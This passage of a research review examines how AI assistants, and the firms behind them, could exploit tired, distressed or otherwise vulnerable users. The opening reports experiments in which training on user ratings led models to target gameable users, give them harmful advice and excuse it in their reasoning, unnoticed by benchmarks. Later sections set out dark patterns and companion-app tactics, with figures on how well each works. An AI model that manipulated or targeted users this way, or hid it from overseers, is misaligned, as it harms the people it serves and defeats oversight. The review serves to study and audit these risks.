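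Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the targeting. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Reading its reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. In a version with 10% gameable users, the model was asked to reason before replying, and it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An airline's assistant might similarly describe the upgrade as a kindness to a tired traveller.

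The experiment used simulated people, and its gameable users had lasting traits rather than a temporary impairment. But the same training could teach a model to use any signal that predicts a better rating, including short messages sent after midnight.

### Evidence from other models

Williams and colleagues also trained larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and again found more harmful behaviour after training. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the original tests for eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used a different training method and made half the users gameable. Their main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated gameable users than other users.

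In the therapy test, larger models targeted gameable users less (the correlation between size and targeting was −0.84). Larger models targeted these users more when acting as a general-purpose chatbot giving advice about trying something harmful for the first time, such as smoking (+0.81). They also did so in political conversations, where the harmful behaviour was echoing the user's views (+0.72).

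Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal partly to the model's role and partly to how it could recognise a gameable user. In the therapy test, the model played a therapist and had notes describing the user as easily persuaded. In the advice test, it was a general assistant and had to infer from the user's writing that they wanted approval. Giving the general assistant a therapist's role was enough to remove the clear link between larger size and more targeting. The results came close to those of the therapy test only when the researchers also added explicit notes and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models appear to respond more carefully to clear signs of vulnerability, but they are also better at finding and exploiting subtle ones.

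This is bad news for the airline because its assistant's situation is closer to the advice test than the therapy test. The assistant has no therapist's role and infers tiredness from the way people write. Adding the line "the user seems tired" might make a safety-trained model more careful, but explicit notes about vulnerability had an unreliable effect when Eshuijs and colleagues added them and kept the differences in writing style.

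The protection in the therapy test seems to come from safety training rather than model size. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without such training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. A developer could not easily tell beforehand which models would resist, because their behaviour before training predicted little and most safety benchmarks didn't help. A sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor in the advice test but not in the therapy test.

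These results support the original finding, but they don't establish that current leading models would behave the same way. The eleven models are no newer than the ones Williams and colleagues used, the user feedback was again simulated, and Eshuijs and colleagues leave open the question of the largest models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) addresses the related problem of detecting such targeting in assistants whose goals are hidden from customers. An airline that retrains its assistant on ratings would benefit most from Williams and colleagues' advice to inspect suspicious conversations from its own training data, because a general benchmark may not include the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

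## What fatigue, mental load and distress do to a person's resistance to persuasion

Targeting tired customers helps an assistant only if they are easier to persuade. There is fairly good experimental evidence that people are easier to persuade when they are busy with another task or have missed a night's sleep. The evidence on other states is weaker, and one popular theory about mental fatigue did badly in a very large test.

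### Load and counterarguments

Suppose the airline's assistant writes that the upgrade is the best way to get some rest. To resist the claim, the traveller has to understand it, remember that a hotel room may be available, see that a bed is more restful than a wide seat, and keep that objection in mind while the next message arrives. Understanding the claim takes little effort, but the later steps, which psychologists call counterarguing, take more. A traveller who is also watching the departures board and texting home may understand the claim but never counter it.

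Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) tested this account in *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda*. Students listened to a message about tuition fees at their university while recording where an X appeared on a screen. The researchers flashed the X more often to increase the distraction. Some students heard weak arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard strong ones. Distraction raised agreement with the weak message but lowered agreement with the strong one.

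This happens because distraction interrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke. A distracted listener has fewer of the objections that weak arguments mostly provoke, and also fewer of the favourable thoughts that strong arguments mostly provoke.

Mental load therefore gives the most help to the seller with the weaker case. If the free flight leaves fourteen hours after the paid one, the airline has a good argument for the paid flight and should want a customer alert enough to follow it. If the two flights leave ten minutes apart, the airline does better with a customer who is too busy to check. So an offer that sells much better to overloaded customers than to rested ones deserves some suspicion, although overloaded customers may simply need it more.

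Noticing a sales tactic takes mental capacity. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied how people judge a salesperson who flatters a customer. They compared people in the customer's position, who had the purchase to think about, with onlookers, who only had to watch. Both groups became suspicious when the salesperson's ulterior motive was obvious, but when it was less obvious, the customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than the onlookers did.

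This is bad news for the stranded traveller, because a sales motive behind the order of a two-item list is very hard to spot. It also suggests that making the motive obvious could help, since even busy people recognised a motive when it was plain enough.

### Statements that people know to be false

People can also protect themselves by discounting a statement once they learn it is false. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, argued that mental load interferes with this too. They drew on Spinoza's idea that people initially believe a statement as part of understanding it, and that any rejection comes afterwards. On the rival view, which they traced to Descartes, people can understand a statement without believing it.

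Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports in which true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other less serious. Half the participants also had to search for the digit 5 in numbers moving across the screen.

The essay *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* reports that participants without the extra task recommended average prison sentences of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Those with the extra task recommended 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it worse. The added mental load increased the difference from one year to about five, even though every false statement was printed in red.

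Later researchers have had trouble finding such a clear effect. In the first experiment of Pantazi, Kissine and Klein's *The Power of the Truth Bias* (2018), 74 students in Brussels listened to similar reports read by a man and a woman, knowing which one was telling the truth. Half of the students also counted every form of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements swayed both groups by about half a standard deviation, and the counting task made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, which presented the reports on a screen much as Gilbert and colleagues had, false statements again affected people with or without distraction.

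Pantazi and colleagues cite an older experiment with a similar result. People viewed the inside of a flat and then read true and false statements about it. They later misremembered seeing things that only the false statements had mentioned, whether or not they had been distracted.

These results suggest that people with nothing else to do are also poor at discarding false information, so an overloaded customer is still at risk. One possible reason for the conflicting findings is that following a continuous story already takes most of a listener's attention, so a second task adds little distraction. In a further experiment, Pantazi and colleagues found a weaker bias towards belief when the statements came as a list instead of a story.

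In the experiment reported in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), people who read a correction of an unfamiliar false claim believed the claim less than people who had read nothing, but the correction had no such effect on people who read it under mental load. When the text affirmed a true claim, average belief rose from 4.03 to 5.49 without load and to 5.11 with it, increases the researchers treat as equal. So load may interfere more with people's use of a warning than with their absorption of a sales pitch. An airline that puts "non-refundable" in small print under a cheerful offer would benefit from that difference.

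### A night without sleep

Sleep loss affects a person until they sleep, whereas the mental load from a distraction ends as soon as the distraction stops. Two of the three sleep-loss studies below report their effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group about 71% of the time.

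Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, kept 46 students awake for 24 hours and let 50 others sleep normally. The students then estimated flight distances between European cities, saw an adviser's estimate and gave a final answer. They knew that one adviser had ranked 7th out of 100 for accuracy and the other 52nd. The better adviser's estimates were off by 16% on average and the other's by 55%.

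On average, sleep-deprived students moved 43% of the way towards the advice, and rested students moved 34%. Most of the difference came from the mediocre adviser. Tired students moved 34% of the way towards that adviser's advice, and rested students 22% (d = 0.78). With the good adviser, the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (d = 0.32).

This resembles the distraction result, since the weaker source gained more from the listener's condition, but the mechanism may be different. The students knew how good each adviser was, and Häusser and colleagues suggest that tired people may deliberately rely on others because they trust their own judgement less.

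Neither adviser had anything to sell, and relying on the good one helped the tired students. Their first estimates were slightly less accurate than the rested students', but after hearing from the good adviser both groups were off by about 23%. This is some of the best evidence that advising a tired person can be a real accommodation. The quality of the advice also matters more than usual, because a tired person is less likely to discount poor advice.

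Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, studied compliance more directly. They repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key, because doing so could destroy study data. Half the students then slept overnight in the laboratory, and the other half stayed awake there. Afterwards, the researchers asked each student to sign a statement falsely saying that they had pressed the key.

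| | Rested (44) | Sleep-deprived (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 18% | 50% |
| Signed after one or two requests | 39% | 68% |

Frenda and colleagues report that the odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times as high after a night awake, with a wide range of uncertainty, from 1.7 to 11.8. The number of people who signed was about 2.7 times as high (22 against 8). Asking again was also effective on rested students, more than doubling the number who signed, from 8 to 17.

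Students who rated themselves at the top of a seven-point sleepiness scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whichever group they were in. A seller might therefore be able to find them with a single question, without a body sensor. The effect of sleep loss was also stronger in students who had given quick, intuitive but wrong answers to logic puzzles a week earlier. Differences in mood did not explain who signed.

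The study's main weakness for this report is that signing had no clear downside for the students. A tired student may sign a false statement to get out of the laboratory but still refuse to spend $180.

Lo, Chong and colleagues (2016) tested whether tired people accept a wrong account of something they have just seen (*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory*). Participants viewed photographs of two crimes and later read descriptions that contradicted 24 details. They then answered questions about what the photographs had shown. Of the 58 young adults, 18 had stayed up all night, 20 had spent five hours a night in bed for a week, and 20 had spent eight.

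Participants who had stayed up all night gave more answers that matched the false descriptions than the rested group (d = 0.99). After a week of short nights, the effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance (d = 0.53). In a second experiment with 54 adolescents, short nights had a similar effect (d = 0.58), which only just reached statistical significance.

None of the differences was significant on a stricter measure, which counted an answer only if the participant also believed the false detail came from the photographs. So tired participants repeated more of the misinformation, but it's less clear that they remembered seeing it. In a chat, the risk might be a message such as "as you chose earlier, I've kept the flexible fare", sent to a customer who never chose it.

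How sleepy people feel may also be an imperfect guide to their susceptibility. The adults who had slept five hours a night felt about as sleepy as those who had been up all night, yet the estimated effect on their answers was smaller. With 18 to 20 people in each group, the comparison is too imprecise to be conclusive.

In all three experiments, a whole night without sleep made people more likely to go along with what they were told. A traveller who got up at 7 a.m. has been awake for only 18 hours at 1 a.m. In their review of sleep and legal testimony, *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, Krizan and Curran (2024) call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary and say that nobody has established how severe the fatigue must be.

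Krizan and Curran distinguish two ways fatigue could produce a false confession, and both apply to sales. A tired person may comply without believing the claim, just to end the exchange, or may become confused enough to believe it. A customer who bought something to end the chat would probably regret it by the next morning. One who believed a false claim might be content until somebody corrected it, so an evaluator has to correct false claims as well as let buyers sleep before judging whether they regret the purchase.

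Findings also conflict on whether tired people know they are impaired. Häusser and colleagues cite experiments in which sleep-deprived people's confidence fell along with their performance. Krizan and Curran cite others in which how sleepy people felt was only loosely related to how well they performed, and betting research in which tired people failed to adjust their confidence and lost more money. If the findings Krizan and Curran cite apply to shopping, an assistant can't rely on exhausted customers to put off a decision themselves.

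### Fatigue from earlier effort

A popular theory called ego depletion would extend these findings to almost everyone at the end of a working day. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Häusser and colleagues offer it as one possible explanation of their result, reasoning that people with depleted self-control are more open to influence. If the theory were right, a company could wear customers down with a long form and then present the offer.

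A 2010 analysis of earlier studies put the average ego-depletion effect at d = 0.62. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, with the hypotheses and the rules for excluding participants fixed in advance. Experts on the theory helped choose the tasks, so the result is hard to dismiss as the work of hostile outsiders.

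In 20 of the laboratories, participants crossed out the letter "e" in a text, following either a simple rule or a complicated one, and then worked on puzzles, some of them unsolvable. In the other 16, they wrote a story, either freely or without using the letters A and N, and then answered questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. According to the theory, people given the harder first task should have done worse on the second.

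The "depleted" group did worse by only d = 0.06, with a plausible range of −0.02 to 0.14. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the "depleted" group would do worse than one from the other group about 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. The data were about four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3, the alternative the researchers had chosen.

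The exclusion rules removed 30% of participants, leaving 2,461 in this analysis. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at d = 0.08. Two other multi-laboratory projects found effects of d = 0.04 and d = 0.10.

The theory doesn't seem to do better when the first task is harder. Writing without the letters A and N felt far more effortful than writing freely (d = 3.09), but its effect on the later questions was just 0.01. The complicated crossing-out rule felt only moderately harder than the simple one (d = 0.46), and its effect on the puzzles was 0.12. The difference between the two effects could be chance, but if greater effort drained more self-control, the writing task should have had the larger effect.

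Supporters of the theory can point to an exploratory analysis in which the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue. This is worth following up, but participants rated their fatigue after the second task. Some may have felt tired because that task went badly, or reported fatigue to explain why they gave up. People who tire easily may also differ from others in ways unrelated to the first task.

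The project's results make it very unlikely that a few minutes of demanding work has a large general effect on self-control. They don't support the idea that a hard form or a day of small decisions leaves customers defenceless. They also don't rule out an effect on sales, because Vohs and colleagues measured persistence and estimation, not persuasion.

The project also does not count against the findings on distraction, in which the competing task and the message arrive together. Nor does it undermine the sleep experiments, because they produced a much more extreme state. The harder tasks raised average fatigue from 2.89 to 3.29 on a seven-point scale, while the night awake in the advice experiment raised it from 1.73 to 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 6. The project does weaken the explanation that sleepless people comply because they have run out of self-control. Most ordinary tiredness, including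 the traveller's, falls somewhere between the effects of a hard fifteen minutes and those of a whole night awake, and these experiments provide little evidence about it.

### Anxiety, anger and stress

Distress can make a person easier or harder to persuade, depending on the emotion involved. Häusser and colleagues cite experiments in which people made anxious beforehand took more advice, apparently because they thought less of themselves, while people made angry took less. A missed connection can produce either emotion, so an assistant that detects only "distress" would not know which effect to expect in a customer.

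The research on anxiety is more worrying. In *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012) found that anxious people relied more on advice and failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. An airline assistant that earns money from upgrades has such a conflict. But the participants were taking advice, not spending money, so the finding may not extend to purchases.

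Durante and Laran (2016), in *The Effect of Stress on Consumer Saving and Spending*, found that stressed people tended to save, but spent more on things they saw as necessities. Durante and Laran explain both as attempts to regain control. If this holds at an airport, a stressed traveller might turn down a lounge pass but buy an upgrade that the assistant presents as the only sure way home. The seller would gain most from making an optional product look necessary, and an auditor could check the assistant's wording for that.

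### How strong the evidence is for each state

The ratings below concern whether a state makes people more likely to accept a claim, follow advice or agree to a request. None of these experiments tested persuasion by an AI system, and only the research on stress and spending involved consumers' money.

| State | Evidence that it raises compliance | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Busy with another task during a weak message | Good | Distraction raised agreement with weak arguments, but lowered it with strong ones |
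| Busy while reading statements labelled false | Mixed | Large effect in Gilbert and colleagues' experiment, none in those of Pantazi and colleagues |
| A whole night without sleep | Fairly good | Three small experiments agree: more reliance on mediocre advice, more false confessions, more answers that repeat misinformation |
| A week of five-hour nights | Mixed | Medium-sized effects on accepting misinformation, statistically significant only in adolescents |
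| Fatigue from a short, demanding task | Poor | d = 0.06 across 36 laboratories, with no direct test of persuasion |
| Anxiety | Mixed | More reliance on advice, including bad advice, but little evidence on purchases |
| Anger | Poor | People took less advice |
| Stress | Mixed | More saving in general, more spending on apparent necessities |
| Ordinary late-evening tiredness | Poor | Most relevant to the stranded traveller, but untested in these experiments |

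## Dark patterns in interfaces and conversations, and who is most affected

An airline can profit from customers' tiredness without detecting it. If every customer sees a countdown beside the upgrade offer and tired people are less able to resist it, they will buy more often. The designer Harry Brignull named such devices "dark patterns" in 2010. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) defines them as interface designs that benefit a service by coercing, steering or deceiving users into decisions they might not make if they had full information and could choose something else.

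Dark patterns and the exploitation of an impaired state overlap, but either can occur without the other. A hidden fee can catch someone who is wide awake, and a seller can exploit an exhausted person by timing an honest offer to reach them in that state.

### The crawl of shopping sites

Mathur and colleagues wrote a program that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, where it opened product pages, put items in the cart and went to the checkout. They then grouped similar pieces of text from the sites and read through the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about one site in nine.

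The true number is probably higher, because the program read only the text on a sample of each site's product pages and so missed most patterns that rely on colour or layout. More popular sites were more likely to have dark patterns. The researchers revisited sites every four hours for five days and found that 157 of the 393 countdown timers were deceptive, because they either restarted with the same offer or ran out without the offer ending. They also identified 22 companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns.

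Mathur and colleagues classify the patterns by technique and by the mental bias each one exploits. The table below regroups some of them by the capacity a user needs to resist them, because capacities are easier to connect with fatigue, overload or distress.

| Capacity | Pattern | Example | Found in the crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Obstruction and nagging | A subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel; the same request again and again | 31 services that were hard to cancel; no separate count of nagging |
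| Thinking time | Countdowns and other urgency | A cart that "expires" in ten minutes | 393 countdowns and 88 vaguer messages |
| Attention | Hidden costs and additions | A $2.99 handling charge on the last page | 5 hidden costs, 14 hidden subscriptions and 7 cases of items slipped into the cart |
| Mood | Guilt-laden wording | A button that reads "No thanks, I hate saving money" | 169 |

The most common pattern, a low-stock message, appeared 632 times. It belongs with the countdowns because it also makes waiting look risky. But how often a pattern appears is a poor measure of its harm. A countdown may only hurry someone who would have bought anyway, whereas one of the 14 hidden subscriptions was an $89 wine-shop service that renewed every year.

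### Whether impairment should make each pattern stronger

Obstruction should work better on tired people, because each extra step takes them more effort and they are more likely to give up. The closest measurement for nagging comes from the false-confession experiment by Frenda and colleagues. After the first request, 36 rested students and 22 sleep-deprived ones had not signed the false confession. When asked again, 9 of the rested students (25%) and 8 of the sleep-deprived ones (36%) signed. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few people it could easily be chance.

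Countdown timers should also work better on tired people, at least if tired people need longer to decide. A 60-second timer makes no difference to a traveller who can compare two fares in 40 seconds, but it cuts off one who needs 90. Watching the clock may also distract people, and in the experiment by Petty and colleagues, distraction mainly helped weak arguments persuade. Mathur and colleagues counted timers and checked whether the deadlines were real, but they didn't test how timers affect buyers.

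The case seems strongest for hidden costs. An overloaded customer is more likely to miss a charge added on the last page. Mathur and colleagues suggest that customers who do notice it may pay anyway because they don't want to waste the effort of filling in their details. Starting again on another site is even less appealing to someone who is exhausted. The evidence here is indirect and comes from the 2020 experiment on corrections, in which people under mental load made less use of a warning than people who were not under load.

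The effect of guilt-laden wording is the hardest to predict. The wording is in plain view, so noticing it takes little mental capacity, but its effect may depend on which emotion the person is feeling. In earlier experiments, anxious people took more advice and angry people took less. A traveller who is angry with the airline may well be happy to press a button that says "No thanks, I hate saving money".

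### Mild and aggressive patterns

*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz in which mild dark patterns more than doubled the likelihood that people would sign up for a suspicious service, compared with a control group. Aggressive patterns provoked distrust and a backlash, while mild ones often escaped notice.

This should worry anyone who relies on customer complaints to reveal the problem. The airline's two-item list with the upgrade on top is about as mild as a dark pattern can be. Inferring tiredness could also help the airline avoid a backlash. If a weaker push is enough for tired customers, the airline can use it only on them, so the rested customers who would be more likely to notice and complain never see it.

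### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot may have no buttons to grey out, but it can flatter users, pose as an expert or keep them talking. Shi and colleagues count such behaviour as a dark pattern if it steers users towards beliefs or decisions they might not otherwise adopt, whether or not a developer intended it. They drew on earlier research and 482 incidents from two public databases to identify eleven patterns in five categories:

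- prolonging use, through padded answers, excessive flattery or simulated romantic and sexual intimacy;
- shaping beliefs, through constant agreement or political steering;
- extracting personal information, through unprompted intimate questions or profiling;
- steering decisions, through brand favouritism or false claims of authority;
- obscuring where an answer comes from, through undisclosed training sources or hidden reasoning.

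For each pattern, the researchers wrote a scenario with two replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In the brand scenario, a user asks which colour of light helps people fall asleep. Both replies recommend warm light, but the manipulative one also lists lamps with prices. In video interviews, 34 people aged 18 to 29 read all eleven pairs and said whether anything felt manipulative.

Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised brand favouritism and 29 recognised false authority, but only 19 noticed padding, 17 noticed flattery and 15 noticed undisclosed training sources. Shi and colleagues' overall figures conflict. They report that participants recognised the pattern in 83% of 374 comparisons, but that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the eleven patterns, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who saw a pattern only after the interviewer had defined it.

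Even 68% is probably too optimistic for everyday use, because participants could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one and the interviewer asked them directly about manipulation. The stranded traveller sees only one screen and isn't asked about manipulation.

The interviews also suggest why an impaired user might do worse. Some participants overlooked a pattern because they were concentrating on getting their answer, and others doubted their own judgement or assumed the AI was right. Both seem more likely at 1 a.m. The defences participants proposed, such as checking other sources or telling the assistant to stop advertising, take effort.

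In 57 of 310 cases (18%), people preferred the manipulative reply even after identifying it as manipulative. Only one of 31 preferred the reply with the product list, but eight of 25 preferred the flattery. In another scenario, a user announces that they have stopped taking their medication, and the assistant praises them for it. One participant found the praise heart-warming, then felt deceived after reading the more careful reply. Distressed people have more reason to want comfort, so they may find this kind of reply hardest to resist when it is most dangerous to them.

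### How models score

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models rather than people, using 660 prompts designed to provoke six behaviours: favouring the developer's brand, cultivating a false friendship ("user retention"), sycophancy, posing as human, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it ("sneaking"). Three language models judged the answers from 14 models and flagged dark patterns in 48% of conversations. The rate was 79% for sneaking and 77% for user retention, but only 13% for sycophancy. Since the prompts invite the behaviour, these rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

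*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ten categories and nearly 40 newer models, released up to about mid-2025. The average rate in English was 28.9%, ranging from 11.7% for Claude Opus 4 in its thinking mode to 43.6% for Gemma 3 27B. The drop from 48% isn't good evidence of progress, because the prompts and judges were different. The rate for the user retention category stayed high, at 75%. The models almost never posed as human (2.1%) but still readily acted as the user's friend.

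One of the new categories, "asymmetry abuse", is close to exploitation. A user admits to lacking knowledge or experience, and the model uses this to steer them towards a choice that benefits its developer or a third party. Liu, Jing and colleagues report a rate of 17.8%. Someone who knows little about mortgages, like someone who is tired, is not in a good position to check the advice, though they aren't impaired in the same way.

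*CogManip* (Yue, Yan et al., 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, in four-turn conversations. GPT-4o played users with psychological vulnerabilities, and the tested model had an objective hidden from the user. A judge scored each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four of the 13 models averaged above 30, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability, so greater capability doesn't seem to make manipulation unavoidable.

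Emotional blackmail was rare in these conversations, but the simulated users tended to resist less where its scores were higher (a correlation of −0.81). This is weak evidence about people, because GPT-4o both simulated the users and judged the conversations. The study also mainly compared models, with the users held constant. Running the same simulated user in tired and rested versions would be easy, but someone would still have to check that real people respond similarly.

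### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when users stay longer. An app can detect that a user is about to leave by checking messages against a list of goodbye phrases, without any sensor. In De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a list of 60 expressions detected farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot.

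The researchers then said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps, each time after four exchanges of small talk in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two people classified the replies. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation, in 37% of cases on average: PolyBuzz in 59%, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

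To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing either one of these tactics or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

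| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds in the chat afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint: the bot "grabs" the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
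| Guilt: "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. Guilt had the smallest effect on time and did the firm considerable harm. It also raised people's intention to criticise the app to others from 35 to 62 on another 100-point scale. Curiosity had by far the largest effect on use and did the firm no detectable harm, even though readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. As with the mild patterns in shopping, a company that tracks its customer losses would have little reason to drop the most effective tactic.

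The extra time is also a poor sign that users were benefiting. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people kept chatting, and anger led them to send more messages without staying longer. The researchers examined 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply and found that 75% of users had repeated that they wanted to leave. An operator that counts messages would record even these repeated goodbyes as engagement. Many users stayed polite, including one who offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

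In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. But the participants were paid and had just started using the bot, so the guilt message may be much stronger for someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

A goodbye shows that a user intends to leave, but not necessarily that they are impaired. Someone who types "can't keep my eyes open, goodnight" signals both. Fatigue might make that person easier to keep in the conversation, because breaking off politely takes effort, or harder to keep, because they badly want to sleep. De Freitas and colleagues can't tell which, since they varied the bot's reply and not the user's state. They also leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into the apps or training produced them.

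### Vulnerable groups and tired individuals

Most evidence on who is most affected concerns lasting differences between people. Shi and colleagues report that Luguri and Strahilevitz found less educated people were more susceptible to mild patterns, but that vulnerability was high in every group. In the chatbot interviews, self-rated knowledge of AI was not clearly associated with recognising the patterns, though the sample was small (34 participants) and young, and many participants had a background in computing.

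Heavy users of companion apps may be more exposed, because longer conversations were more likely to contain a farewell, and more than half of very long ones did. Part of this may be an artefact, since a longer conversation has more chances to include one of the 60 phrases counted as farewells.

None of these studies compares the same person rested and tired. Shi and colleagues showed everyone both versions of each reply, but in a single sitting, and De Freitas and colleagues assigned different people to different messages. The differences between education groups don't show the effect of tiredness either, because they could come from reading skill, income or experience with contracts, none of which changes when a person gets tired. Even a lawyer who normally spots every trick may miss most of them when tired.

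To test whether tiredness makes people more susceptible to a dark pattern, researchers would have to show tired and rested travellers the same screen with and without the pattern, and check whether the pattern adds more sales among the tired. Comparing the groups only on the screen with the pattern wouldn't be enough, because tired travellers may buy more upgrades from any screen, including a fair one. Testing the same people both tired and rested would be better, since it would remove the effect of lasting differences between people.

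## Experiments in which people are persuaded by AI

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of an AI that senses a person's state and uses it to persuade them. In the study, 24 people argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size.

### A chatbot with access to the user's body

Participants wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. They first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with 20 statements on topics such as AI ethics and the cost of living. Each person then picked four topics they had a clear opinion about and discussed each one for six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued the opposite view in replies of at most two sentences.

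In two of the four conversations, sensing was on. At every turn, the model received figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with their resting values. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither the data nor the instructions. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so they couldn't tell from the equipment whether sensing was on.

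The researchers also varied what participants knew. Participants had two conversations, one with sensing and one without, before anyone told them that the chatbot could use the sensors. The experimenter then told them, and they had two more conversations, again one with sensing and one without. Everyone therefore went through all four combinations of sensing and disclosure (a 2×2 design). In the conversation without sensing that followed the disclosure, participants believed that the chatbot was reading their body when it wasn't.

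Before disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 2.33 out of 7 without sensing and 3.75 with it. Sensing raised the rating by 1.42 points, with a plausible range of 0.66 to 2.17, but even the higher rating is slightly below the middle of the scale.

Participants rated their agreement with each statement again afterwards. Over the whole study, they moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). They moved away from it in six conversations of each kind. These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral. On average, participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it.

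After participants were told about the sensors, the difference in rated persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. Disclosure may protect people, but it always came at the midpoint, so participants may instead have been losing patience with the chatbot. The timing favours disclosure as the explanation, because average ratings rose slightly from the first conversation to the second, dropped from 3.24 to 1.96 right after disclosure, and then stayed about the same.

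The study found no clear evidence that disclosure reduced the effect of sensing on participants' opinions, though it was too small to rule this out. People who know about the sensors may think less of the chatbot but be just as easy to persuade. One participant who knew about them said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." This is partly why Wei and colleagues recommend showing users when sensed data are shaping a reply.

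### What the sensor data contributed

The main experiment can't separate the effects of the data and the instructions, because the chatbot always received both together. A smaller test beforehand did separate them. Five people supplied 63 remarks, each paired with a raised heart rate and the emotion they reported. The researchers generated replies with and without the data and the instruction to use it. Four judges, who didn't know how each reply had been generated, decided whether it adapted to the person's emotion.

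| | Instruction to adapt | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | 251 of 252 judgements (99.6%) | 7 of 252 (2.8%) |
| No sensor data | 38 of 252 (15.1%) | 18 of 252 (7.1%) |

The data had no visible effect unless someone told the model to use them. This helps auditors, because they can ask to see the written record of an instruction to adapt. A newer model might use the data without being told to, and a model trained on sales might learn to do so.

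The judges assessed whether the chatbot adapted its replies, but not whether it adapted them to the right emotion. A model given another person's heart rate, or random numbers, might have adapted just as visibly and persuaded just as well, but neither test included such a condition. The experiment therefore shows that sensing and adapting together changed how persuasive the chatbot was, but not that it read anyone's emotions correctly.

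The chatbot may have been more persuasive with sensing on because it asserted more and asked less, an explanation that has little to do with emotion. In the conversation logs, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing on, against 92% with it off, and conversations were slightly shorter with it on. If this explanation is right, an operator could get the same result without any sensor by telling its assistant to stop asking questions.

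### Why the true effect is probably smaller

The study has other limits. All 24 participants came through university channels, each conversation was on a different topic, and GPT-4 Turbo is an old model. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only large estimates can be distinguished from chance.

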